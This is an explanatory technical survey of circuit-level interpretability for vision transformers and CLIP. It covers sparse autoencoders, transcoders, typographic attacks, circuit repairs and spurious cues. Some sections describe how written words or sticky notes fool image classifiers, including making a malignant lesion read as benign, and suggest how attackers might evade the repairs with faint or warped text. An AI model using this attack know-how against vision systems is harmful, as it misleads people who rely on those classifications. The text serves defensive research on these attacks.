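Here x is the list of activations at one point in the network, for example one token's residual stream after layer 5. The matrix W_enc turns x into a strength for each feature in a dictionary, which usually has several times more features than the layer has neurons. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W_dec holds a direction for each feature, and adding up the active directions gives x̂, an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b over many images to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

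Since only k features can be active at once, the autoencoder does best if each feature captures something that often occurs by itself. If a neuron responds to cat faces and car fronts, the dictionary can have a separate direction for each, and both directions can include that neuron. But training rewards only an accurate copy, so a feature need not mean anything to people or be one that the model uses.

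InceptionV1's curve detectors are a good test of the method because researchers already knew a lot about them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained autoencoders on the five early-vision layers. For the part that contains the curve detectors, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were neurons. When Gorton tested the features on drawn curves, some closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons, and others responded to curves those neurons didn't cover.

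Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different directions. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each direction and one that still responded to both. In sparser autoencoders, the feature for both directions became weaker and the other two became stronger. This suggests the combined feature was an artefact, but it also means the features found depend partly on the sparsity setting. Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples instead of a systematic count.

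*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is a larger study of three vision transformers: a standard classifier, CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions. The researchers trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream throughout each model and labelled 6,600 features by hand. They and 16 people with no background in the field also rated a mixture of features and raw neurons from the standard classifier, without knowing which was which. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons at every layer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for such things as the narrow space between two objects.

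### Tracing a circuit through the features

The residual replacement model, which gives that study its name, links the features of one layer to those of the next. To estimate how much feature u influences the answer by way of a later feature d, it uses a form of attribution patching:

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′)

The score m is the target class's score minus the average score of all classes. The first factor is how fast m changes with d, the second is how fast d changes with u, and the third is how far u is from u′, its median over the dataset. In the invented network, if A has a median of 0, the importance of A → C is 2 × 1 × (2 − 0) = 4.

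The program starts in the last layer and keeps the k features that matter most for the class. In the layer before, it keeps the k features with the strongest links to those it has already chosen, and it repeats this step back to the first layer. Earlier methods ranked features by their links to everything downstream, so a feature could be selected for its effect on features outside the circuit.

A vision transformer handles hundreds of tokens for a photograph, so linking every feature at every token to every other would take far too long and produce an unreadable graph. The researchers therefore average each feature over all the tokens and don't separate the effects of attention from those of the MLPs. This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so finding a circuit takes a few seconds per image. They also correct the gradients, which are unusually noisy in vision transformers, by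 cutting or rescaling some of the paths used in backpropagation.

The resulting circuits can be small enough to follow. With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple starts with features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and features for round fruits by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature that responds only to Granny Smiths combines the colour and the shape. This feature persists to the end of the network, where it contributes most to the answer.

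Replacing the class score m with the activation of a feature gives the circuit for that feature. The researchers did this for a curve detector in the standard classifier and found that colour-contrast features feed line detectors, which feed simple curve detectors and then a more complex one. Cammarata and colleagues had found much the same sequence by hand in InceptionV1. This similarity between two such different architectures is better evidence for universality than the anecdotes available in 2020.

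Some nodes in these circuits are error nodes, which contain whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct and have no known meaning. The researchers accepted autoencoders that left up to 15% of the variance unexplained, and error nodes can feed later features like any other node. A circuit may therefore reproduce the model's behaviour well partly because of activity that nobody has explained.

### Measuring faithfulness and completeness

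Two measures show how much of the model's behaviour a circuit accounts for. Let G be the whole model, C the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. Faithfulness is the share of the score that remains when only the circuit is intact:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is the only thing missing:

completeness = (m(G without C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

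A good circuit has high faithfulness and, confusingly, low completeness, so the researchers report 1 − completeness. The circuit that pruning found in the invented network has a faithfulness of 4/5 = 0.8. Removing the circuit's three connections leaves only A → score, so the score is 1. Completeness is then 1/5 = 0.2, and 1 − completeness is 0.8.

The table gives faithfulness, in per cent, for 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers also tested the selection method of Rajaram and colleagues, which they had to rebuild from its published description.

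| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, by the method of Rajaram and colleagues | 56.3 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| Neurons, by the residual replacement method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Features, by the residual replacement method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

Features did much better than neurons, especially in CLIP, where circuits of neurons did little better than random features. Each figure, including the 94.1%, is the area under a curve that covers many circuit sizes, from no features to all of them, with the median as the replacement value. The apple circuit, with three features per layer, could therefore be much less faithful than 94.1%.

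Much of the improvement comes from the corrected gradients. Without the correction, features scored 74.2% on ViT and neurons 26.3%, against 24.9% for random neurons. Żukowska and colleagues didn't test a gradient method with this correction, so some of Vi-CD's large advantage over EAP-IG may be due to noisy gradients that others have since learned to correct. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because Żukowska and colleagues measured accuracy, and a model can lose much of a class's score while still ranking that class first.

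Completeness is less useful for judging which circuit is better. On ViT, 1 − completeness was 99.6% for the chosen features and 78.1% for random ones. Removing features of almost any kind evidently impairs the model badly, so a high value is weak evidence that a circuit contains the right features.

### Transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one point in a network, while a transcoder imitates a step of the computation. It takes the input to an MLP, turns it into a few active features, and predicts the MLP's output from them. Each feature has fixed input weights and fixed output weights, so researchers can calculate a connection between two features directly from the weights, much as Olah and colleagues did with neurons.

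*CLT-Forge* (2026) credits Anthropic with introducing the cross-layer version in 2025, for language models. For layer l, with MLP input x and predicted MLP output ŷ, it computes

z_l = φ(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{j ≤ l} W_dec,j→l z_j

where φ is a function that leaves only a few features active. An ordinary transcoder uses only z_l, the features of its own layer, to predict that layer's output. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, it tends to rediscover the same feature in one layer after another, which fills the graph with duplicates. In the cross-layer version, a "wheel" feature from layer 4 can contribute to the outputs of layers 5 to 11 as well, and the graph needs only one node for it.

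If transcoders imitate the MLPs well enough, the model should still work with transcoders in their place. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CLIP with a 100-class version of ImageNet. The figures below are for a model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels.

| MLPs replaced, for all tokens | Ordinary transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
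|---|---|---|
| None | 80.42% | 80.42% |
| Last five layers | 80.02% | 80.44% |
| Last nine layers | 76.54% | 75.36% |
| All twelve layers | 70.10% | 68.90% |

The cross-layer transcoders captured about 90% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs on average, but the small errors build up from layer to layer. A circuit that runs through all twelve layers of transcoders therefore describes a model that is noticeably worse than the original. Accuracy fell less in a model with 16-pixel patches, from 84.34% to 80.94%.

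Accuracy hardly changed when Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced all twelve MLPs for the class token alone. It rose to 80.86% in the 32-pixel model and fell to 84.02% in the 16-pixel model. This is a much easier test, because the original MLPs still process every patch and attention can still carry their results to the class token.

The cross-layer version did not make the replacement more accurate. Its advantage lies in the connections it makes visible. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, used it to produce a global circuit, which summarises how features tend to interact in general, as well as circuits for single images. For the global circuit, they first calculate how strongly feature s writes in the direction that a later feature t reads:

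w(s → t) = (Σ_l W_dec,s→l) · W_enc,t

The sum covers the layers between s and t, and the dot multiplies the two lists of numbers term by term and adds the results. These raw weights can be misleading because all features share the residual stream and unrelated ones overlap by accident, so Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often the two features are active together. A raw weight of 5 between features that are active together 0.1% of the time becomes 0.005, while a raw weight of 1 between features that are active together 20% of the time becomes 0.2.

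To test the global circuit, they took 50 ImageNet classes and, for each class, set the ten features with the largest global weights to their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. It fell only to 48% when they chose the ten features by raw weight alone and to 50% when they chose them by co-occurrence alone. Ablating random features raised it slightly, to 66%. The effect was smaller in the standard classifier, where accuracy fell from 70% to 44%, and in DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, where it fell from 76% to 62%.

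Chen and colleagues describe the global circuit as independent of the input, but this holds only for the raw weights. How often two features coincide depends on the photographs used for counting. A cue that is rare in those photographs gets a low weight even if it has a strong effect whenever it appears, so a small circuit built from the largest weights may leave it out. This matters for debugging because ordinary testing also tends to miss rare cues.

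For a single image, Chen and colleagues multiply the activation of s by the gradient of t with respect to s, sum the results over all tokens, and discard the nodes and edges with little influence on the class score. In a circuit for a school bus, features for colours and textures feed into features for wheels and windows, which feed into features for working vehicles and school buses. In CLIP, the transcoder circuits were on average 24.4% better on faithfulness and 22.1% better on completeness than circuits from sparse autoencoders with the same dictionary size and sparsity. The comparison did not include the residual replacement model, so it doesn't show whether transcoders are better than that model.

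### What the different circuits show and hide

| Kind of circuit | Shows | Hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pruned connections (Vi-CD) | Which heads and MLPs pass on the signal that a class depends on | What the signal means, and any cue present in both images |
| Features in the residual stream (residual replacement model) | Which features lead to an answer, layer by layer | Where in the image they are, whether attention or an MLP links them, and what the error nodes contain |
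| Cross-layer transcoder features (Chen and colleagues) | Which features tend to interact in general, and which do so on one image | Most of the work of attention, and the transcoders' own errors |

For the engineer whose model labels a painted wall "freight car", a feature circuit can show a graffiti feature feeding the freight-car score, which gives the engineer a hypothesis to test with other photographs. Vi-CD would at best return a list of heads and MLPs. The engineer could switch off the connections between them, but would have to guess what else those connections carry.

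Averaging over tokens, however, largely discards the position of the graffiti. Suppose one photograph shows graffiti on a wall beside a clean freight car, and another shows it on the car beside a clean wall. After averaging, both give roughly the same list of active features (graffiti, wheels, wall). If the model treats the photographs differently, the reason is probably how attention combines the patches, which feature circuits leave out. Vi-CD at least keeps the attention heads as separate senders, so it can identify the ones that matter.

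A circuit that combined named features with the attention heads that move them would answer both questions. For future work, Chatzoudis and colleagues propose adding attention to cross-layer transcoders, and Żukowska and colleagues propose looking inside each connection for the neurons that carry its meaning. People still have to name the features. The 6,600 labels for the residual replacement model cover only 200 features per layer, a small part of each dictionary.

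## When words in an image override the object

A typographic attack adds written words to an image so that the model reports the words instead of the object. The attacker needs only a pen and a sticky note. Several teams have traced the cause inside CLIP and used what they found to build repairs, making this one of the clearest complete examples of debugging with circuits.

### Neurons for an object and its name

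Goh, Olah and colleagues examined convolutional CLIP image encoders in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). One neuron near the end of a mid-sized model fires for photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and an image of the word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal. By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

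These neurons suggested a way to fool the model. One of them fires for piggy banks and for the string "$$$". OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that making this neuron fire could cause the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also shows a meerkat with the word "iPod" written over it eight times. The model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Handwritten labels on everyday objects often changed the model's classification too.

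Finding the neurons that explain the confusion isn't enough to fix it, because switching off the piggy-bank neuron would remove its response to piggy banks as well as to "$$$". An engineer needs a point in the network where the written word and the object are still represented separately.

The problem has persisted since 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark in which 99 vision-language models lost 26% of accuracy on average under typographic attack.

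### Locating the heads that pass on text

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for that point in five OpenCLIP vision transformers. They took photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and wrote the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, so its accuracy shows how easily one can read a piece of information from that layer.

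The probe for the object improved gradually from layer to layer. The probe for the written word did badly in the first half of the network, improved abruptly in the second half, and exceeded 99% at the last layer of every model. These probes use only the class token, so the jump shows when information about the word reaches that token. The patches may well contain information about the letters much earlier.

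Accuracy generally rose after the attention stage of a layer and fell after the MLP, so Hufe and colleagues concentrated on attention heads. To find the relevant ones, they added words to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little text. They scored head i in layer ℓ by how much of its attention went to the words:

T_i,ℓ = Σ_x [ Σ_t 1(t) A_t(x) / Σ_t A_t(x) ]

Here A_t(x) is this head's attention from the class token to patch t of image x, and 1(t) is 1 for patches with text and 0 otherwise. Suppose a head gives 0.5 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to text patches and 0.2 to other patches. Its share for that image is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The words occupied the two lowest rows of patches, which make up a seventh of a 14 by 14 grid, so a head with no preference for text would average about 0.14.

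In the Base model, most heads showed no special preference. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe began to improve rapidly only after the layers containing these heads. The highest-scoring head also attended more than usual to some ordinary ImageNet photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright tags.

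### Switching the heads off

A head can attend to text and still pass on nothing that affects the answer, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause. Dyslexify uses it only to decide which heads to test first:

1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and set its contribution to the class token to zero. Leave its contributions to the patches alone.
2. If accuracy on the attacked images doesn't improve, restore the head and go on to the next.
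3. If it does improve, leave the head off, as long as accuracy on clean images stays within one percentage point of the original model's.
4. Stop when a head would break that limit, or after ten unsuccessful heads in a row.

The resulting circuits contain at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy is in per cent, before and after the repair.

| Model | Heads switched off | Clean images | Attacked images |
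|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.36 → 75.00 | 46.94 → 66.84 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.76 → 79.52 | 51.90 → 72.22 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.74 → 83.40 | 54.08 → 75.34 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.24 → 82.58 | 46.70 → 68.76 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.06 → 84.72 | 61.90 → 78.64 |

ViT-G gains the most, at 22.06 points. The repair recovers 60% of the accuracy that ViT-G lost to the attack, and 72% to 73% of what the other models lost. Some of the remaining loss is probably unavoidable because the words cover part of the picture.

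The repair also worked on photographs of real objects with sticky notes, even though the search used only words added by computer. On one set of 180 such photographs, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model.

Hufe and colleagues also tested the mechanism by adjusting the heads gradually. They set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value α, then rescaled its attention to the patches so that the total remained 1. For example, if a head originally assigns 0.4 to the class token, 0.45 to a text patch and 0.15 to another patch, setting α = 0.9 reduces the text patch's share to 0.45 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.075. Raising α in the circuit's heads made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective, as one would expect if the heads carry the written word from the patches to the class token.

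The team then tried the repair on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for classifying skin lesions. An attacker could write a word on the image to make the model classify a malignant lesion as benign. On a melanoma dataset, added text cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and the repair raised it to 81.4%. The repair also slightly raised accuracy on clean images from the same dataset, to 84.4%. It helped much less on HAM10k, a dataset with seven diagnoses, where added text cut accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5% and the repair raised it only to 24.4%.

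### Steering the connections

Dyslexify removes everything a head sends to the class token. Żukowska and colleagues intervened more narrowly on OpenCLIP. Using circuits of connections found with Vi-CD, they removed only the part of the signal that changes when someone adds words to the picture.

For each component in the circuit, they compared its activations on photographs with and without the words. The average difference, after scaling each activation to the same length, gives a direction v for every patch position. When the model processes a new image, the method measures how far each activation h points in that direction and subtracts some of it:

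c = (h · v) / (‖v‖² + ε)

h′ = h − α max(0, c) v

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero, and α sets the strength of the steering. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then c = 3, and α = 0.5 changes h to (1.5, 4). If h points away from v, it doesn't change.

Żukowska and colleagues tested large words, many small words, and words along the image's border, which they call bezel text. Attack success is how often the model's top answer is the written word.

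| Text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Small | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Bezel | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report each result at the steering strength that cuts attack success by about 90%, so the fall in attack success is less informative than the change in accuracy. At that strength, clean accuracy drops by little more than one point for large and small text but by more than seven for bezel text, which they attribute to the bezel text being more intrusive. Accuracy on attacked images also rises by less than attack success falls. With large text, attack success drops by 36 points and accuracy rises by 15, so many images that no longer get the written word as their label still get a wrong one.

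Steering random circuits of the same size did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that the choice of connections matters. Steering only the connections into the early layers also reduced attack success. This result fits the probe results if the early layers process the letters within the patches and later heads carry the word to the class token.

The circuits came from 13 attack words already known to work and from the same three layouts used in the test. The averages therefore measure defence against fairly familiar attacks.

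The same steering method also helped with misleading words in captions. RoCOCO, a benchmark for matching images with text, adds danger-related words to captions to disrupt the search. Steering with the circuit for "rifle" cut the rate of manipulated results from 11.68% to 4.86% and raised the share of searches that ranked the correct item first from 40.4% to 43.5%.

### Finding text heads without labels

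Dyslexify needs labelled photographs to measure accuracy after each head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead select the heads by examining the features inside them. They train a sparse transcoder on the attention stage of each layer in the last fifth of the network. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to exactly one head.

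They then use two scores to separate text features from object features. The Clarity Score measures how similar a feature's most strongly activating images are to one another, using the average cosine similarity of their CLIP vectors. A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its images all show similar cats, while a feature for a certain string of letters scores low because it fires for camera lenses, book covers and shop signs that share only those letters. The method selects heads whose average score is at least one standard deviation below the mean for their layer.

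The second score requires adding text to unlabelled images. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly each patch supports a feature, and compares the average for text patches with the average for the rest:

normalised text score = text / (text + rest)

Liu and colleagues disabled the selected heads by setting α to 1 in the attention formula from Dyslexify, so the class token receives nothing from the patches through those heads. The largest improvement was on photographs with sticky notes, where ViT-H went from 39.4% to 86.2%.

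As a control, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads for each of the five models, from the same late layers and each as large as the set chosen by Clarity Score. On average, disabling a random set changed accuracy on attacked images by between −5.1 and +7.9 points, depending on the model. Disabling the chosen heads raised it by between 12.8 and 23.3 points, more than the best random set in every model, although the margin in ViT-bigG was only 0.2 points. Disabling random sets also reduced accuracy on clean images far more than disabling the chosen heads did.

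The Clarity Score is vulnerable to the failure it is meant to find because it measures image similarity with CLIP, which judges two images to be similar if they contain the same word. When Liu and colleagues deliberately limited the scoring images to five different words, text features began to score like object features. In ViT-H, the correlation between the score's ranking of heads and their measured effect fell from 0.28 to zero. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which learns without captions, avoided the problem.

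Another test replaced the added words with scrambled letter shapes. The text score ranked the heads in a similar order (rank correlation 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H), so the heads evidently respond to the look of writing, whether or not it forms a word. In ViT-B, even scoring the heads with a blank border identified the influential ones about as well as using real text, so some of its "text" heads may attend to borders in general.

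### Acting only when a head fires strongly

A head that is permanently off can no longer help with images that contain no text. Liu and colleagues therefore added a gate, which measures the size of what each selected head adds to the class token:

φ(x) = ‖(Σ_t a_t v_t) W_O‖

Here a_t is the attention paid to token t, v_t is the content that the head takes from it, and W_O contains the head's output weights. The researchers record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of φ on images without text. When a new image arrives, they disable the head only if

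(φ(x) − μ) / σ > θ

With μ = 2, σ = 0.5 and θ = 1, the head stays on until φ exceeds 2.5.

The gate helped most in ViT-bigG. Its clean accuracy had fallen from 85.4% to 82.1% when the heads chosen by Clarity Score were disabled on every image, but was 84.9% with the gate. However, the gate also weakened the protection, lowering average accuracy across the five models from 82.4% to 76.8% on the sticky-note photographs. The gated version isn't quite label-free, because the researchers chose θ by measuring accuracy on attacked images.

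### How circuit repairs compare with other defences

Older defences fine-tune the model or learn a transformation of its output vectors. Defense-Prefix, from 2023, learns an extra token to place in the captions and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Training the token requires labelled images with misleading text.

Liu and colleagues compared it with both circuit methods on five models. The figures are average accuracy in per cent. RTA-100 contains 1,000 attacked images from mixed sources. Disentangling and PAINT are small sets of photographs with sticky notes, and the last set uses an image-editing model to add things like neon signs and billboards.

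| Defence | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Text score with gate | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

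The circuit methods do at least as well as the learned prefix in most columns. The ranking among the circuit methods is less certain. With more data, Hufe and colleagues had obtained better results for Dyslexify, including 72.2% on PAINT, higher than anything in the table. PAINT has only 110 images, so a one-point difference is about one photograph.

At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues tested a much simpler defence: they used a text detector to find the words in each image and blurred them before passing the image to CLIP. On the attacked ImageNet photographs, blurring did better than Dyslexify in all five models. For ViT-G, accuracy was 79.56% with blurring and 68.76% with Dyslexify. Blurring changed accuracy on clean images by at most 0.3 points.

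An engineer who only wants the best accuracy under this attack should therefore probably start with blurring. Dyslexify is more practical in one respect, because the model is edited once with no extra work per image, whereas blurring requires running a text detector on every image. Blurring also works without any explanation of why CLIP makes the mistake. The circuit provides one, since a small set of heads carries the written word and changing those heads changes the answer.

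Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, present a defence that needs no access to the model's internals. It finds text likely to affect the answer to the question, replaces it with two different irrelevant texts, and checks whether the answers agree. They report a recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%. The defence can protect commercial models whose weights are secret, since it doesn't require switching off heads, which nobody outside the company could do.

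The circuit repair also has problems in larger systems built on CLIP-like encoders. Dyslexify protects the class token, but systems such as LLaVA also give the patch tokens to a language model, and those can still contain the word. Liu and colleagues instead set the selected heads' entire output to zero in several such systems. On moderately difficult attacks, Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 71.3% to 73.5%, while InternVL3.5 8B stayed at 60.7%. Gemma-3 12B gained about a point, but zeroing random heads worked equally well except on the hardest attacks. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains from a related intervention on the same benchmark, so the choice of method may matter a lot.

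### A model that can no longer read

Clean accuracy on ImageNet is a poor measure of how much reading ability the repair removes, because few of those photographs require reading. Hufe and colleagues measured the loss directly with IIIT5K, a set of word images that the model has to match to a list of candidate words. With the shorter list, the repair lowered ViT-B's accuracy from about 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-bigG's from about 74.8% to 54.5%.

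Losing the ability to read may be acceptable in a model that diagnoses skin lesions, where writing on the image should not affect the diagnosis. It would be a serious drawback in a system that sorts medicine packets, since the name on the packet is often the best evidence of what is inside. Hufe and colleagues recommend their repaired models only where manipulation is a greater risk than losing the ability to read.

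Text can also help with ordinary classification. On a dataset of aircraft types, the repair lowered ViT-L's accuracy by 1.74 points, more than the one-point limit used to build the circuit. Perhaps lettering on the aircraft had helped the original model, although the heads may also have other functions.

The gate is unlikely to solve this because it responds to how strongly a head fires, and a genuine shop sign should make a text head fire about as strongly as a misleading sticky note does. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's reading ability their method removes.

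### Attackers who know about the repair

Security researchers usually test a defence with adaptive attacks, designed by someone who knows how the defence works. Hufe and colleagues did not do this, arguing that it isn't feasible because one cannot use gradients to optimise written words against the repaired model.

This is a weak reason, since an attacker doesn't need gradients. They could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whichever works best. The choice of word alone matters a lot. When Żukowska and colleagues covered images with small text, "orange" became the top answer on 84.3% of them and "projectile" on none. *Not What You Asked For* describes an earlier attack, SceneTAP, that uses a language model to choose misleading text that looks natural in the scene and to place it where it is most likely to work.

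Liu and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks either, but they suggest that some might succeed, such as severely warped or very faint text. An attacker could also look for text that acts through heads the method left on. Faint writing might also evade the gate by keeping every selected head just below the threshold while still influencing the answer. The published figures are averages over attacks that existed before the repair, but a fair test would search for the most damaging text against each repaired model.

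## When the model relies on the wrong cue

A classifier can make similar mistakes without anyone attacking it if it relies on a spurious correlation, a cue that appeared with the right answer in training but is not what makes that answer right. For example, models trained on ImageNet rely on graffiti to recognize freight cars.

Ordinary testing tends to miss a model's reliance on graffiti to recognize freight cars. ImageNet has no class for painted walls, so few of its test photographs show graffiti without a freight car, and when a photograph shows both, the graffiti helps the model choose the right label. An engineer has to look for the cue in the training photographs or inside the model.

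### Finding the cue in the training photographs

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for such cues. They call a cue harmful if it can make the model predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. Graffiti does this for freight cars, bird feeders for hummingbirds and eucalyptus leaves for koalas. A harmful cue can even override another object that is in the picture. The model labelled photographs of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although ImageNet has a class for bees.

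The search uses the last layer of neurons before the class scores. A class score is a weighted sum of these neurons, so for any photograph one can list how much each neuron contributes to "freight car". Neuhaus and colleagues made this list for every training photograph of the class and applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which a set of lists varies most. Some freight cars have graffiti and others don't, so the neurons that respond to graffiti rise and fall together, and one component can capture them. The score then splits into a constant and a contribution α from each component:

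freight-car score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + …

A person still has to work out what the components mean. For each of ten components per class, a researcher looked at the five training photographs with the highest α and an image generated to maximize α. If these consistently showed something other than the object, the researcher marked the component as spurious. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

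To see whether the cues were harmful in practice, the team sorted 9 million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, by α and examined the top 625 for a given cue. For graffiti, all four classifiers tested labelled 179 of these photographs "freight car" even though they contained no freight car. Three of the four had not been used in the search for cues, so the training photographs are probably at fault, rather than how one model learned from them.

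The method depends on the cue varying between photographs. Nearly every freight car stands on rails, so the contribution from rails would vary little, and the analysis could miss it.

### Subtracting the cue from the score

Once someone has marked the spurious components, a repair called SpuFix removes what they add to the score:

repaired score = score − Σ max(α, 0), summed over the spurious components

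Suppose a painted wall scores 7 for "stone wall" and 9 for "freight car", and 4 of those 9 points come from the graffiti component. The repair removes those 4 points, so the freight-car score drops to 5 and the model labels the image "stone wall". The freight-car score of a real freight car with the same graffiti might drop from 14 to 10, which would still be high enough to keep its label.

SpuFix corrects the freight car score when graffiti on a wall raises it, but it leaves negative contributions unchanged. A clean freight car has less graffiti than the average freight car in the training data, so its graffiti component is negative and SpuFix does not raise its score.

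Neuhaus and colleagues measured the effect of SpuFix with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue without the object. They used the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random photograph of the real object a higher class probability than a random photograph of the cue alone. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. SpuFix raised the average AUC from 0.630 to 0.763 in the model used for the search. To transfer the repair to another model, they find the direction in that model's last layer that best tracks α over the training photographs. In a vision transformer trained only on the 1,000-class ImageNet, the transferred repair raised the average from 0.850 to 0.859.

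These photographs are deliberately hard, because the collection includes only those that at least two of the four classifiers misclassified as the object. The AUC therefore doesn't measure how often a model mislabels an ordinary painted wall.

### A circuit for the same mistake

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* shows the model's dependence on graffiti in a circuit traced for one photograph of a freight car with graffiti. The circuit keeps three features per layer. A "freight car" feature in layer 10 receives its main inputs from three features in layer 9, which respond to graffiti, containers and wheels. The graffiti feature is the shortcut, since containers and wheels are parts of a freight car and graffiti is not.

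They did the same for six other classes from the list that Neuhaus and colleagues had compiled, and found the known cue in each circuit:

| Class | Feature ablated |
|---|---|
| Freight car | Graffiti |
| Hummingbird | Bird feeder |
| Koala | Eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | Water jet |
| Hard disc | Label |
| Gondola | House or river |
| Racket | Tennis court or player |

They then ablated that one feature per class and tested the model on other photographs.

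| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| One feature ablated per class | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The circuit repair achieves about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement. This is a good result, since the repair uses a feature chosen from a single photograph and SpuFix uses all the training photographs of the class. It suggests that the feature represents graffiti in general, not something peculiar to that photograph.

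A small drop in the accuracy column could still mean a large drop for the seven classes. ImageNet's validation set has about 50,000 photographs, so a drop of 0.1 points is about 50 new errors. The seven classes have only about 350 photographs between them, so if all 50 errors fell there, their accuracy would drop by 14 points. SpuFix changes only the score of the class it repairs, whereas ablating the graffiti feature removes it for every class that uses it. The study doesn't report accuracy for individual classes, so we can't tell whether any of them got worse.

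The researchers also knew which cue to look for, so the experiment is a fair test of whether a circuit contains a known shortcut, but a weaker test of whether someone could discover one this way. Graffiti looks out of place beside containers and wheels, but an engineer without the list might well have accepted "tennis court" as a sensible part of the circuit for a racket.

### Searching for cues without a person

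Chen and colleagues tried to find wrong cues automatically with their global circuit, in which each edge weight is the raw weight between two features times the share of images on which both fire. They took the feature with the most influence on the class score, here "freight car", and used the edge weight from each earlier feature to measure how much the model relies on that earlier feature. They then counted how often each earlier feature fires together with "freight car" on photographs of that class. The photographs came from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome, so that the peculiarities of any one collection would matter less. They flagged a feature as spurious if it had a strong edge weight but rarely occurred with the class.

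Here is an invented case with 100,000 varied images, in which the "freight car" feature fires on 100.

| Earlier feature | Raw weight | Images on which both fire | Edge weight | Share of freight-car photographs on which both fire | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 3 | 80 | 3 × 80 / 100,000 = 0.0024 | 80% | Causal |
| Gravel | 0.2 | 80 | 0.2 × 80 / 100,000 = 0.00016 | 80% | Common, but little used |
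| Graffiti | 24 | 10 | 24 × 10 / 100,000 = 0.0024 | 10% | Spurious |

Graffiti needs eight times the raw weight of wheels to reach the same edge weight. With a raw weight of 6, its edge weight would be only 0.0006, and the search might miss it. The method is therefore best at finding rare cues with exceptionally large weights.

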